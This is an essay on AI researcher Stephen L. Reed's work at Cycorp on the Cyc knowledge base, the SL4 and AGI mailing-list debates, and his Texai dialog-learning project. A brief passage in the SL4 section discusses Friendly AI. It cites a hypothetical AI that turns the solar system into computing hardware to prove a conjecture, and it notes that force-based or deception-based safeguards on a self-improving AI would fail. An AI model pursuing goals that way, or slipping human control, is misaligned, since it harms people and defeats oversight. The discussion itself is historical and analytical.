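# Stephen L. Reed: his work at Cycorp, the Texai project and after

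## Reed's career in outline and the projects he worked on

Stephen L. Reed is a programmer and artificial-intelligence researcher in Austin, Texas. From 1999 to 2006 he worked at Cycorp, which runs Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge in formal logic so that a computer can reason with it. He then started Texai, an attempt to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. From 2014 he worked on designs for blockchains, the shared ledgers that underlie cryptocurrencies. Much of his thinking about AI survives in his messages to two email lists of the 2000s, SL4 and the AGI list, whose members discussed how to build machines at least as intelligent as humans and what might follow.

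### Education and employment

Reed joined Cycorp in 1999, according to his message *Re: Development models* (2005). In *Re: Seeking CYC critiques* (2008), he wrote that he had left in August 2006 after seven years, and that his non-compete agreement ran out a year later. In *Roadmap for the Texai project* (2007), he dated the start of his own work from that departure. Nearly every other date comes only from The Org, a site of company staff profiles, whose entry *Stephen Reed* cites no documents.

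| Years | Place and post | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1973 | Stony Brook University, B.S. in applied mathematics | The Org |
| 1973–1974 | University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, graduate study in computer science | The Org |
| 1974–1985 | Undocumented | None |
| From 1985 | Convergys, programmer | The Org |
| From 1988 | Florida Power and Light, supervisor and programmer | The Org |
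| 1999 to August 2006 | Cycorp, senior programmer and project manager | Reed for the start, Reed for the end |
| From 2006 | Texai, founder | Reed |
| 2012 | Trip Champ, consultant | The Org |
| From 2014 | AI-Blockchain, co-founder and chief scientist | The Org |

Stephen Reed is a common name, but one man evidently wrote all of these messages. Cycorp appears in the signatures from 2002 and 2005 and Texai in those from 2007 and 2008, and in the later messages he mentions his seven years at Cycorp.

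Before Cycorp he was a business programmer. At Florida Power and Light, an electric utility, he was lead programmer and "batch architect" of the second version of its Customer Information System. Batch jobs, such as a utility's billing, process many records together without user interaction. The profile gives only the starting years of his positions, so it is unclear how long he stayed at the utility or whether he worked anywhere else before 1999. In 2008 he said he had four years' experience with Smalltalk, an early object-oriented programming language, but not where he had gained it.

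Reed was interested in general AI before he joined Cycorp. In the 2005 message he recalled that before 1999 he had hoped a single motivated person could build an AGI by combining other people's published research with open-source software. Six years at the company had led him to think instead that the work needed a large, integrated team, because each part requires specialist knowledge and "any one area of specialization could entrap the sole inventor." Less than a year later he left Cycorp to start his own project.

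The Org describes Reed as a senior programmer at Cycorp and as manager of three projects for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Reed confirmed one of these, writing that he was Cycorp's first manager for Rapid Knowledge Formation, a DARPA program on getting knowledge into computers faster. He was not an ontological engineer, Cycorp's name for the specialists who enter knowledge into Cyc by hand. Reed (2002), introducing the company's work to SL4, described them as "non-programming logic experts". By his 2005 account, programmers made up about half of a staff of roughly fifty, while philosophers worked out how to express common sense in logic. So Reed knew Cyc mainly through its software and contracts, which bears on how to read what he later wrote about it.

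The division was not absolute. According to a 2012 conference biography on the event site Sched, he wrote a paper with Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, on mapping other ontologies into Cyc. In 2007 he also expected to write some more Cyc-style knowledge about verbs himself.

The record of Reed's years after Cycorp is less clear. By April 2007, with the non-compete agreement still in force, he kept Texai's source code on SourceForge, a public host for open-source software, according to a message of his that Ben Goertzel (2007), another AGI developer, quoted in reply. The Org lists him as founder of the "Texai Project" in 2006 and of "Texai" in 2010. The profile does not explain the difference, but the second entry may mark when the project became a business, since the 2012 biography calls it a startup. Reed also consulted for Trip Champ, a travel venture, elaborating its founder's idea of how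 much intelligent behavior a virtual travel concierge should have. He still presented himself that year as the founder of Texai, so he probably did the consulting alongside it.

### Cyc, CycL and OpenCyc

Cyc is a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules written in a formal language that a program uses to draw conclusions. A knowledge base's ontology consists of its vocabulary and the statements that define how its terms relate. It specifies what kinds of things there are, which kinds belong to broader kinds, and what relations can hold between them.

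Lenat started the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, and Cycorp took it over in the mid-1990s. Software that contains only the knowledge of one specialty can do very well within it but tends to fail on problems its makers did not foresee. Lenat's solution was to supply the background knowledge that people take for granted. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, a 2006 Cycorp paper by Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, reports that twenty years of work had taken about 900 person-years and produced more than 2.2 million assertions about more than 250,000 terms.

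In CycL, Cyc's language, a relation comes first, followed by the things it relates, all inside parentheses. The following example uses vocabulary from *Terms, Predicates, Functions, Connectives, Constraints, Sentences, Rules, Rule Macros and Knowledge*, a lecture by Cycorp Europe researcher Witbrock (2009). The example omits the prefix that marks Cyc's constants.

```
(isa Rover Dog)
(genls Dog Mammal)
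(implies (isa ?DOG Dog)
         (anatomicalBodyParts ?DOG Ear))
```

The first line means that Rover is a dog, because "isa" places an individual in a collection. The second means that every dog is a mammal, because "genls" places one collection inside another. The third is a rule that anything that is a dog has ears, and the question mark in it marks a variable.

Suppose somebody asks whether Rover is a mammal. None of the three lines contains the answer, so the inference engine, the part of the program that draws conclusions, uses the axiom that defines "genls": if collection A lies inside collection B, and X belongs to A, then X belongs to B. With Dog for A, Mammal for B and Rover for X, the first two lines satisfy both conditions, and the engine can conclude (isa Rover Mammal). By putting Rover in place of the variable in the third line, it can also conclude that he has ears. An engineer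 writes the second and third lines only once, and they apply to every dog that anyone enters afterwards. Outside mathematics, most of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so they allow for exceptions such as a dog that has lost its ears.

Much of the ontology exists to rule out nonsensical statements. Matuszek and colleagues give the example of the relation "biologicalMother", whose first argument must be an animal and whose second must be a female animal. Such constraints let Cyc reject the formal equivalent of "Julia gave birth to a prime number" without a special rule about people and numbers. CycL also allows statements about relations themselves, which ordinary first-order logic does not. Reed acknowledged a drawback of this expressiveness in 2002: a user can describe a problem fully in CycL and Cyc may still be unable to answer the question.

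Cycorp released part of this for free as OpenCyc. The company planned to release it on July 1, 2001, with about 6,000 concepts, but postponed it to late summer, according to a notice on the OpenCyc site quoted in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list message of June 2001. It came out the following spring, and De Oliveira announced version 0.6.0b to subscribers on April 4, 2002, in *opencyc announce*. In 2006 OpenCyc had 47,000 terms and 306,000 assertions, and by 2012 it had about 239,000 concepts. Cycorp had withdrawn it by 2017.

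OpenCyc, the free version, contained much less knowledge than the term counts suggest. In 2006 it had between six and seven assertions per term, compared with nearly nine in the full knowledge base, and most were either statements like "every dog is a mammal" or constraints on how to use a term. Rules like the one about ears were scarce. Matuszek and colleagues conceded that people who criticized this scarcity were partly right, but argued that the critics overlooked how much common sense the definitions and constraints already contain. That argument is reasonable, but a program given only the facts that a dog is a mammal and cannot give birth to a number would still have very little information about dogs. OpenCyc also had almost no linguistic content. Witbrock told his audience that this content consisted essentially of strings naming each term.

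OpenCyc appealed to independent developers because it was free, came with a working inference engine, and could be built into their own software. Licensing was a concern, though. In the 2007 exchange, Goertzel asked Reed whether a system that had read Cyc and kept only what it had inferred from it would still count as a derivative product that customers must license. Reed used OpenCyc as the starting point for Texai. He derived his own lexicon from it and published a subset in RDF, a web standard that represents knowledge as three-part statements of subject, relation and object.

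### SL4, the AGI list and their vocabulary

The name SL4 is short for "Shock Level Four". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about superhuman AI and its risks, had graded ideas about the future by how startling they were, with level four the most startling. In *Re: META* (2000), he explained that he intended a person's shock level to measure what they could take in stride, regardless of what they knew. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to February 6, 2000, five months before the founding of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.

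SL4 had grown out of an older futurist list, the Extropians, and was stricter. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one, and said it preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. He wrote there, as did Goertzel and the programmer Wei Dai. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an early member, describes AGI as the biggest subject. Members argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default, and Yudkowsky held that it would be dangerous. The memoirist came to agree with him but says that some people never did.

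Reed introduced himself to the SL4 mailing list in May 2002, about six weeks after the first release of OpenCyc. The list soon affected his work. In *Albus / NIST / RMA* (2002), a message from the end of June, he thanked "Ben", most likely Goertzel, for pointing him to the engineer James Albus, whose robot control design later became part of the plan for Texai.

The AGI list came later and was more practical. Goertzel started it in 2004, along with a companion list on the Singularity, the point at which machines would surpass human intelligence. On the AGI list, people who were building systems compared notes, and outsiders asked them questions. In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson asked for the best critiques of Cyc, and Reed's reply gives the date of his departure. Reed also discussed Texai in a separate Google group with a similar name.

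Members of both lists used the term "seed AI" for an AI built to improve its own design and so become more capable than the program its makers wrote. Some thought they were close to having one. Goertzel (2002), in *New Novamente team members sought*, was recruiting on SL4 for his Novamente project. He expected the finished program to be "a seed AI capable of initiating a hard takeoff", meaning a sudden climb far past human ability, and had a 300-page manuscript setting out its mathematical design.

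"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for the problem that such a program would raise. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he applied it to AI systems that make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and used it to mean that they act to benefit people and do not harm them. He was describing behavior, and did not assume that copying human feelings of friendship into a machine was the way to produce it.

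Because an AI might improve itself past the human level quickly and keep going, Reed ruled out any safeguard that depends on its being unintelligent or believing something false. Such a safeguard could work well for a while and would then fail completely. He also advised designers to assume that they could not hold an AI by force.

Yudkowsky considered an objection based on a story in which people ask an AI to prove a mathematical conjecture and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do so. He replied that the story horrifies us only because we can all see that this is unfriendly. If designers could build an AI that fully understood whatever in people makes that judgment, they might not need to surround it with prohibitions. The argument depends mainly on that condition, since an AI could understand human judgment perfectly and still not act on it. Much of Yudkowsky's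 book is about designing goals so that an AI would act on that judgment.

Cycorp's researchers took a different approach to seed AI. Reed wrote to SL4 in 2002 that they "(naturally) believe that the KB [knowledge base] is the key". On this view, Cyc would first need the vocabulary to describe its own behavior. Its engineers would then let the contents of the knowledge base govern that behavior and elaborate it until they had a seed AI.

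## Building AI on a hand-made knowledge base: Cycorp, 1999 to 2006

Cycorp's hope of developing a seed AI from a knowledge base went back to two programs Lenat wrote before Cyc. The Automated Mathematician, his doctoral project of 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. By Lenat's account it rediscovered the prime numbers, but after a while it produced nothing more of interest. Its successor, EURISKO, could also search for new rules of thumb, but it stalled in much the same way. Lenat concluded that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that people would have to write down common knowledge by hand until a program had enough to learn the rest itself. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a critical history of the project, Lenat predicted that Cyc would then read ordinary text and run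 its own scientific experiments.

### The case for the knowledge base

When Reed joined SL4 in May 2002, he wrote that Cycorp was working hard to create a real AI. Another member asked for details, and Reed listed what Cyc had and what it still lacked. It had more than 100,000 terms in a single hierarchy, more than 10,000 relations and over a million facts. It could produce an English sentence for each of its assertions but could parse only some simple sentences. Cycorp had adapted an open-source planner, a program that works out sequences of actions. Its first product, Cyc-Secure, used the planner to find ways an adversary could break into a computer network. A strategic military facility was already using Cyc-Secure.

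Reed was equally frank about what Cyc lacked. It had no reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to favor behavior that has earned a reward. It did not pursue goals, start tasks of its own or modify its own code. Reed also conceded that Cyc's average of ten assertions per term was "very far short of what an AI needs to know about a concept."

Most of these gaps concern acting and changing, and the plan for a seed AI addressed them by having the knowledge base describe and govern Cyc's own behavior. Most programs cannot reason about the code that contains their procedures. If Cyc's procedures were assertions like any others in the knowledge base, Cyc could draw conclusions about them, and changing an assertion would change Cyc's behavior.

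The plan is attractive because adding knowledge and improving the program would become the same job, which Cycorp already knew how to do. Its weak point is the last step, elaborating that behavior until it amounts to a seed AI. A program that can follow a written description of its own behavior can't necessarily write a better one. Reed did not explain how Cyc would acquire that ability, which is most of the problem of building a seed AI.

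### Getting knowledge into Cyc

Writing knowledge by hand was slower than Lenat had expected. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 350 person-years. By 2006 Cycorp had put in well over twice that and still had not finished. Rapid Knowledge Formation, the DARPA program on which Reed managed Cycorp's work, aimed to remove this bottleneck by letting subject experts teach the computer directly, without training in logic or help from an ontological engineer.

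*Mapping Ontologies into Cyc* (Reed and Lenat, 2002) gives an example of how the tools worked. An expert enters the statement that something called TR1 can kill people. The program prompts the expert to say whether TR1 can also kill a broader group, such as primates or mammals, and then how it kills, for instance by infection or wounding. The first answer shows how general the fact is, so the expert need not repeat it for every species. The second links TR1 to what Cyc already contains about infections or wounds. Experts could also test new knowledge while entering it.

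Both questions rely on knowledge that someone has already entered into Cyc. After the program's first year, Reed and Lenat expected that similar tools for describing databases would work best "at the fringe of what Cyc already knows", and that Cycorp would first have to build up Cyc's knowledge of such systems. An expert in a subject that Cyc barely covered would still have needed ontological engineers to add basic knowledge of it first.

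Reed wrote in 2008 that Cycorp had performed to DARPA's satisfaction, but that experts never became able to extend Cyc rapidly without the engineers stepping in. Part of the reason, which Reed had given a year earlier, was that Cycorp had tailored the tools narrowly to the subjects DARPA chose for its evaluation and did not really use them for anything else. He still thought the original design was right, and he took it up again in Texai.

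Cyc could also grow by absorbing knowledge that other people had already organized. This was the subject of the paper with Lenat and of Reed's work on the DARPA Agent Markup Language (DAML), a language for marking up web pages so that programs could use their meaning. Different groups describe the same things in different vocabularies, and Cycorp offered Cyc as the common reference between them. Reed and Lenat show the simplest case with a county in New Zealand, which has the code NZ86 in a US government standard:

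```
(synonymousExternalConcept Waikohu-CountyNewZealand
    FIPS10-4Information1995 "NZ86")
(geopoliticalSubdivision NewZealand Waikohu-CountyNewZealand)
```

The first assertion means that the code and Cyc's term for the county stand for the same thing. The second places the county in New Zealand. When an outside term only partly matches one of Cyc's, a different relation records the overlap. How much material Cycorp had mapped or imported varied greatly by source.

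| Source | Contents | Mapped or imported |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 10-4 | Codes for countries and their subdivisions | 3,418 terms |
| MeSH | Medical subject headings | 252 terms |
| SENSUS | General ontology of 70,000 terms | 201 terms |
| WordNet 1.6 | English words grouped by meaning | Over 12,000 Cyc terms |
| Open Directory | Web directory with over 400,000 classes | Over 10,000 classes, later removed |
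| CIA World Factbook 1997 | Facts about countries | Over 5,900 facts |

The Open Directory mapping failed because the directory kept changing. Whenever its volunteer editors reorganized a category, they lost the identifiers that Cycorp's links relied on. The links needed more and more repairs until Cycorp gave up and deleted them. Hand-made knowledge therefore took work to maintain as well as to create, at least where it depended on a source that other people could change.

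Cyc's background knowledge helped catch mistakes. In a workshop for US Army intelligence, Cycorp fed Cyc names and descriptions that another program had extracted from documents. In one case the source treated the word "Algerian" as a place, while Cyc's parser read it as a person. Cyc rejected the mapping because it could infer that no person is a country: persons are living things, countries are organizations, organizations are artifacts, and no living thing is an artifact. But this check could not restore a meaning that the parser had missed, as when it recognized only the car in the phrase "car full of explosives".

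*Cycorp Intent of Work* (Reed, 2002), a plan for DAML dated November 27, made automatic mapping the main new task for 2003. Cyc's parsers would suggest matches for each outside term based on its name and its position in its own hierarchy. The tool would then find more matches by comparing the structure of the two vocabularies around the first ones. For example, if both vocabularies had terms for vehicles and trucks, an unmatched outside term between those two would probably match a Cyc term between them.

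Another planned tool would translate between two outside vocabularies by combining their mappings to Cyc. Cycorp had by then imported 32 vocabularies. Mapping every pair directly would take 496 mappings, while going through Cyc would take only 32. However, an error in one of those mappings would carry over into every translation that used it.

OpenCyc belonged to the same effort. Reed later said that he had lobbied for its first release and then created it with De Oliveira. Two months before the release, a slide on the program's website listed OpenCyc among the things Cycorp was to provide (DAML, 2002), so the sponsor's expectations supported his lobbying. He told SL4 that one motive was to encourage everyone to use a single vocabulary for common sense. That summer he announced a developers' chat channel and public test servers in the project news on SourceForge (De Oliveira and Reed, 2002).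 By November people had downloaded more than 30,000 copies, and Reed expected over 100,000 downloads in 2003, when a Windows version would be available. But downloads are a better measure of curiosity than of use, and a common vocabulary is useful only if many developers adopt it.

### Albus's control loop and the need for a team

None of this work gave Cyc goals or a way to act on them. A month after sending SL4 his list of what was missing, Reed described a possible remedy. James Albus, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had developed a hierarchical control system, which the institute used for factory automation and automated vehicles. Each module in it runs the following loop:

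1. Actuators, such as motors, act on the outside world.
2. Sensors pick up relevant data from it.
3. Sensory perception organizes the data.
4. The module updates its internal model of the world.
5. A value-judgment component rates how good the perceived situation is and reinforces the behavior associated with it.
6. Behavior generation computes new commands for the actuators, and the loop begins again.

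Many such modules form a lattice, a layered network in which a module can connect to several others above it. Each module passes its perceptions up and receives tasks from above. For any one high-level goal, the lattice reduces to a tree, in which each module receives tasks from only one module above it. In an automated vehicle, for example, a high module might be responsible for reaching a gate, a lower one for getting around an obstacle, and the lowest for turning the wheels.

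The design would address weaknesses in Cyc. Value judgment would supply reinforcement learning, and tasks handed down the lattice would supply goals. Cyc already had the reasoning and the planner that Reed found missing from NIST's free software, which mainly handled communication between processes. He therefore wanted Cycorp to rebuild the design with its own components, and was preparing an internal presentation to argue for it. He warned that success was "not assured" because the design was so different from how Cyc worked. He also thought highly of Albus's work, adding that AGI might well come out of NIST if nobody else did anything.

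The design seems to have had some influence at Cycorp. In the November plan, Reed proposed to build the automatic mapping tool with "a goal-oriented hierarchical control structure supporting machine learning and reflection". This closely resembles his June description, though the plan does not mention Albus. A tool for matching vocabularies was a much smaller use of the idea than a general set of behaviors for Cyc. His later use of Albus's hierarchy in Texai suggests that he could not do all he wanted with it at Cycorp.

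In September 2005, Reed argued on SL4 that AGI needed a large team, citing Cycorp as evidence. He acknowledged that most of the mailing list's members disagreed with Cycorp's assumptions and doubted its accomplishments. To inform them, he described ten kinds of specialist at the company. These included programmers who maintained the software that ran Cyc's Lisp code, others who worked on inference or user interfaces, and linguists who wrote parsers.

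The list is good evidence of how much expertise Cyc needed, but weaker evidence about AGI in general, because a different design might not need the same skills. Four of the ten groups also involved managing the company, winning contracts or keeping the computers running. Still, his warning that a lone inventor could get stuck in one specialty does not depend on the exact list, and it applied to him once he left to work on his own.

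In these three messages to SL4, from May and June 2002 and September 2005, Reed wrote nothing about Friendly AI. He mentioned Yudkowsky only once, to say that Yudkowsky's writings described well the shortcomings of semantic nets, which represent knowledge as networks of linked concepts. Reed's silence on Friendly AI doesn't show what he thought of it, and he may have discussed it in other messages.

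### Yudkowsky and Hanson on Cyc

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had been arguing about Cyc since before Reed joined the company. In 1998 Hanson cited Lenat's view that AI already had most of its big insights and now needed a great many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had met none of its major goals. He thought common sense might well be important, but that a semantic net could not contain it.

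Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that Cyc's symbols had plenty of connections to one another but hardly any content of their own. He thought Cyc might understand "before" or "cause", because the meaning of such words lies largely in how they relate other things, but not "red" or "ball". This is a stronger objection than saying Cyc knows too little, because adding more assertions of the same kind would not answer it. Reed had a partial reply in 2002, when he said that Cycorp distinguished between an object inside the program and the thing outside that it refers to, but that distinction does not give the program any experience of the thing.

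The main objection came in Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He wrote that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, not knowing many things, and least of all "tape-recording" parsed English sentences as Cyc did. He thought early AI researchers wrote down the wrong thing because people can recite what they know much more easily than they can describe how they learn. In his view, architecture mattered most, including built-in methods such as looking for causes in the environment.

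Hanson defended Cyc in *I Heart CYC*, published on December 1, 2008, after Yudkowsky had remarked that Lenat was wasting his life on it. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible, and thought that anyone who admired EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from writing it. He doubted that Cyc's developers would disagree with most of Yudkowsky's points, since they too wanted a program that learned for itself and were entering knowledge by hand to get it to that stage. Hanson granted that people could criticize many of Cyc's particular choices, including its secrecy and its focus on answering questions rather than acting. But he thought no other knowledge base came close to it in size, scope and integration, so if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should want to import it.

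The disagreement also mattered for predicting how suddenly AI might surpass people. If the architecture matters most, one insight could produce a very rapid improvement, but if knowledge matters most, progress should be more gradual. Hanson added that Cyc gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon, since it held such a small fraction of common sense. He also found it hard to see how such a system could be very dangerous as long as it only drew conclusions and asked questions. But the plan Reed had described in 2002 was to give Cyc behavior of its own.

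Hanson noted at the end of the post that an email conversation with Reed had influenced it. He did not say which points came from Reed, so the remark about danger is evidence only of Hanson's view.

Hanson had expected AI systems that could use Cyc to arrive well before any that could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing without needing Cyc first. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the ability to learn matters more than a store of hand-written sentences. However, the models needed an enormous amount of text to become capable, which fits Hanson's emphasis on knowledge better than Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few deep insights.

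### Reed's criticisms and Cyc's later history

By late 2008 Reed had been away from Cycorp for two years, and he warned that his knowledge of it was becoming outdated. He mostly criticized the software and the business, which he had known best. He did not criticize the idea of a hand-made knowledge base, and he was still building on OpenCyc.

One piece of evidence came from Project Halo, a competition in which three research groups tried to show human-level competence at answering chemistry questions. According to Reed, the other two teams used purpose-built problem-solving modules, while Cycorp used its general inference engine, with additions for chemical equations where needed. Cyc reasoned from principles and gave detailed justifications, but the evaluators rated it lower because the justifications were too complex and it took too long to run. Since the test covered only one subject,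 Cyc's breadth could not improve its rating. But the test did show that breadth had drawbacks, even on questions where explicit rules should work well.

Reed criticized Cyc's handling of English more harshly. He pointed out that Lenat, a mathematician, had designed Cyc's logic to be independent of any human language. Cycorp always employed at least three linguists with doctorates, but they had to maintain many old parsers, all of which had led to dead ends. Reed had seen sentences of more than fifteen words take a very long time to parse. The code for interpreting English was separate from the code for generating it, so Cyc could not interpret every sentence it could generate. The ontological engineers had little reason to enter new concepts in English, because pointing and clicking was faster.

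Cycorp's funding made these problems harder to fix. The company relied mostly on government research contracts, and in 2006, according to Reed, it had no funds of its own for improvements that no sponsor wanted. While still at the company, he had written more hopefully that its managers tried hard to choose contract work that also advanced the AI. Both accounts can be true, but a single, fast English system was the sort of project that might not be covered by any contract. Without one, experts could not easily teach Cyc, and the company continued to depend on its ontological engineers. Reed designed Texai around English conversation partly to avoid that dependence.

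Cycorp later found commercial customers, as MIT Technology Review reported in *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Neural networks already dominated the field by then, but the article noted that many people still saw their lack of common sense as an important weakness, which left Cyc with a plausible role. Lenat died in 2023. In his tribute, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agreed with him that a useful AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world, but treated how to encode and use it as a further question.

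Liu judges that Cyc failed. It had grown to about 30 million assertions and taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, nearly six times the labor Lenat had estimated in 1986, but the learning he had predicted never began. Liu credits Cycorp with unusual financial stability for a small technology company, and says commercial work has fully funded the company since 2016. But the known applications use standard methods for building expert systems, combining data and retrieving information, and Liu found no sign that Cyc's common sense gave the company an advantage over its competitors.

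Liu also blames Cycorp's secrecy and insularity. Cyc never competed on public benchmarks, and around 2015 the company removed most of what it had published about the system. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that Cyc did more than anyone has documented, although a company with a working general intelligence would have had strong commercial reasons to demonstrate it. OpenCyc might have let them check, but it closed without becoming the common vocabulary Reed had hoped for.

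## Texai and teaching a program through conversation: 2006 to 2013

Texai kept Cyc's way of storing knowledge as logical statements but changed who would supply them. Reed would write by hand only enough English for the program to hold a simple conversation. People he called mentors would then teach it the rest by talking to it. He called this first stage the bootstrap dialog system. *Bootstrap Dialog* (Reed, 2009), a paper for the second conference on artificial general intelligence, AGI-09, describes it most fully. The paper cites Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educate it.

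### From a small English to self-improvement

The plan had five stages:

1. Reed hand-codes a controlled language, an English deliberately restricted to a minimal vocabulary and grammar.
2. Mentors use it to teach the program more words and grammar rules.
3. Once the program has enough grammar to read dictionary definitions, it converts them into logic.
4. Mentors teach it skills.
5. The program uses those skills to improve itself.

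In the 2007 discussion of his roadmap, Reed called it a "disputed hypothesis" that symbolic logic and old-fashioned AI would work. He thought a compelling English dialog system would make the later stages more plausible. By February 2008 he wanted Texai eventually to program itself in machine language, with "no source code, just bits". He thought this might make it ten times faster.

The last two stages were the least developed. Early in 2008 a reader of Reed's blog proposed testing whether the program could read a short specification and write a Java server that sends back whatever its clients send it. Reed answered that it would first need to understand network connections, how to serve several clients at once, and how to compose and test a Java program. He expected most of the effort to go into teaching it this background, and thought it could work from written specifications only after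 learning the subject.

Richard Loosemore, another member of the AGI list, doubted that this would carry over to real programming, which keeps raising unfamiliar problems. He gave the example of Apple's programming tools, which had changed so much that every book about them was out of date. A program that knew only what people had taught it would get stuck on such problems unless it could find and understand the right textbook. The difficulty is greater for self-improvement, since a program that surpassed its makers would eventually have nobody to teach it the next step.

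### Agents as proxies for people

Texai was to consist of many agents, each with particular skills and belonging to an "agency" with its own mission. Reed planned to organize them in Albus's control hierarchy, which he had earlier hoped to bring to Cyc. Users could talk to a shared copy of Texai over the internet or download their own for better performance. Each agent would store the knowledge it was using locally, with encrypted duplicates elsewhere on the network.

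Reed's main idea for finding mentors was to put the agents to work in human organizations. Each member would have one or more agents as proxies for the roles they filled. Someone who approved invoices and also hired staff might have two. This would pair every agent with a person who knew the job and had a practical reason to teach it. But a new agent would know almost nothing, so the first mentors would have to do a lot of work before they benefited. Reed hoped for "a multitude of volunteers".

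He also had to reach those volunteers at home, where routers normally block incoming connections. In a May 2008 mailing list exchange (John, 2008), Reed turned down a suggestion to build on Skype because its network was closed and he had restricted himself to free software. He preferred n2n, a free program for connecting computers directly, and would consider Skype only if the open alternatives failed. Still, he took Skype as evidence that such a network could serve several hundred million people without costly central equipment. He estimated that a couple of rented servers at $30 a month each could keep track of a million Texai users.

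Matt Mahoney, who maintained a benchmark for text compression, told Reed that the obstacle was economic, because people needed a reason to install the software. Mahoney also warned that malicious users might insert false information while posing as someone with a good reputation. Reed already planned to verify users' identities and attach their credentials to whatever they taught, which would show who had taught a false statement but would not reveal that it was false.

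### What Texai started with

Reed stored Texai's knowledge as RDF statements. The paper gives the following sizes.

| Component | Contents | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCyc extract | About 130,000 concepts | 640,110 |
| WordNet 2.1 | About 113,000 sets of synonyms | 4,134,543 |
| Wiktionary | A dictionary written by its users, as of September 2007 | 3,330,020 |
| CMU Pronouncing Dictionary | Over 125,000 word forms and their sounds | 3,772,770 |
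| Merged Texai lexicon | The combined dictionary | 10,407,390 |

He built the merged lexicon around WordNet, adding pronunciations and the Wiktionary senses that did not conflict with it. Most of its ten million statements give the forms, sounds and definitions of words, and the definitions are in English that the program could not yet read. Knowledge of the world in logical form came mainly from OpenCyc, with about five statements per concept. Cyc's average was twice that, and Reed had found even that far too low. The extract also kept only statements relating two named things, which would exclude rules like the one about dogs having ears.

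Only about 12,000 of WordNet's synonym sets, roughly one in nine, had a matching term in OpenCyc. For the rest, Texai could find a definition but had no link to Cyc's logic. Reed expected mentors to complete the relevant links and to create new concepts where OpenCyc had none.

### How it parsed "the book is on the table"

Reed based the language system on construction grammar, a theory that treats a language as many pairs of a form and its meaning, idioms included. An idiom such as "on the table", meaning open to negotiation, can therefore have its own entry next to the ordinary rule for prepositions. He took the method for applying rules from Luc Steels's Fluid Construction Grammar and the English constructions from Jerry Ball's Double R Grammar. Steels's program did not work word by word and Ball's could not run in reverse, so Reed wrote his own. One of the paper's rules, in simplified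 form, is:

```
preposition (relates ?subj to ?obj) + noun phrase (refers to ?obj)
    <=>  prepositional predicate (relates ?subj to ?obj)
```

The rule, used from top to bottom, recognizes "on" followed by "the table" and records that something, ?subj, is on the table. Another rule then fills ?subj with the book. The same rule used in the other direction turns that meaning into words. Texai would also parse each sentence before uttering it, to make sure it could understand it. Reed meant this to avoid the mismatch he had seen in Cyc.

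In the paper's main example, Reed first gives the program knowledge of a room and a book. The program then reads "the book is on the table" strictly from left to right. "Book" can mean an ordinary book or a sheath of paper such as a matchbook. "Is" has two possible meanings. "On" can describe a device that is running or a position on a surface, and "on the table" can also be an idiom. Combining these freely would give twelve readings. The parser starts a new branch for each alternative but keeps only the best few. The maximum number it keeps, for instance four, is called the beam width.

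The program chooses among the branches by looking for connections with what is already in its knowledge base. Reed supposes that this contains rules such as "a room may typically contain furniture" and "a table is a type of furniture". The program follows links outward from the room and from the table, and the two paths meet at furniture. The program then adds this connection to the possible meanings of the sentence. The search fades after a few links because otherwise it would connect things that have little to do with each other.

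The program then scores the readings by a method from Walter Kintsch, a psychologist who studied reading comprehension. Each statement is a point in a network. Statements that mention the same thing have positive links, and statements from rival readings have negative ones. Activation spreads along the links until it settles, and the program chooses the best-connected reading. For "the book", the paper lists four statements for an ordinary book, four for a rival reading called "sheets bound together on one edge", and two for the table and book already in the conversation. Only the ordinary book shares Cyc's term for a copy of a book with the remembered one, so the program should choose that reading. The connection through furniture should likewise favor reading "table" as a physical table over a negotiation.

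But Reed never states which reading the parser chose. The rules about furniture are also a supposition, and he had supplied the helpful context himself. The paper reports no accuracy test, so this one sentence is its only evidence of how well the parser chose between meanings.

Discarding readings during parsing is fast, but a parser that never backtracks cannot recover a reading it dropped too soon. When Lukasz Stafiniak, another list member, asked in April 2008 what would happen if an early choice proved inconsistent, Reed said he would at first keep such sentences out of the controlled English and later adopt Ball's approach, in which the parser adjusts what it has built to fit an unexpected word. In "no airspeed or altitude restrictions", for example, the word "or" shows that "airspeed" is only the first half of a pair.

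### Lessons from mentors

Reed conceded that defining dictionary words in terms of one another might seem "circular and shallow", but he expected it to let the program answer questions better than a search engine could from the same text, and to prepare it for learning skills. At first, only words about language would be grounded in the program's own experience. Texai could receive and produce utterances and observe what a mentor said to it, but it had no comparable contact with a ball or the color red. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that Cyc's symbols were empty, though Reed postponed the rest of the problem.

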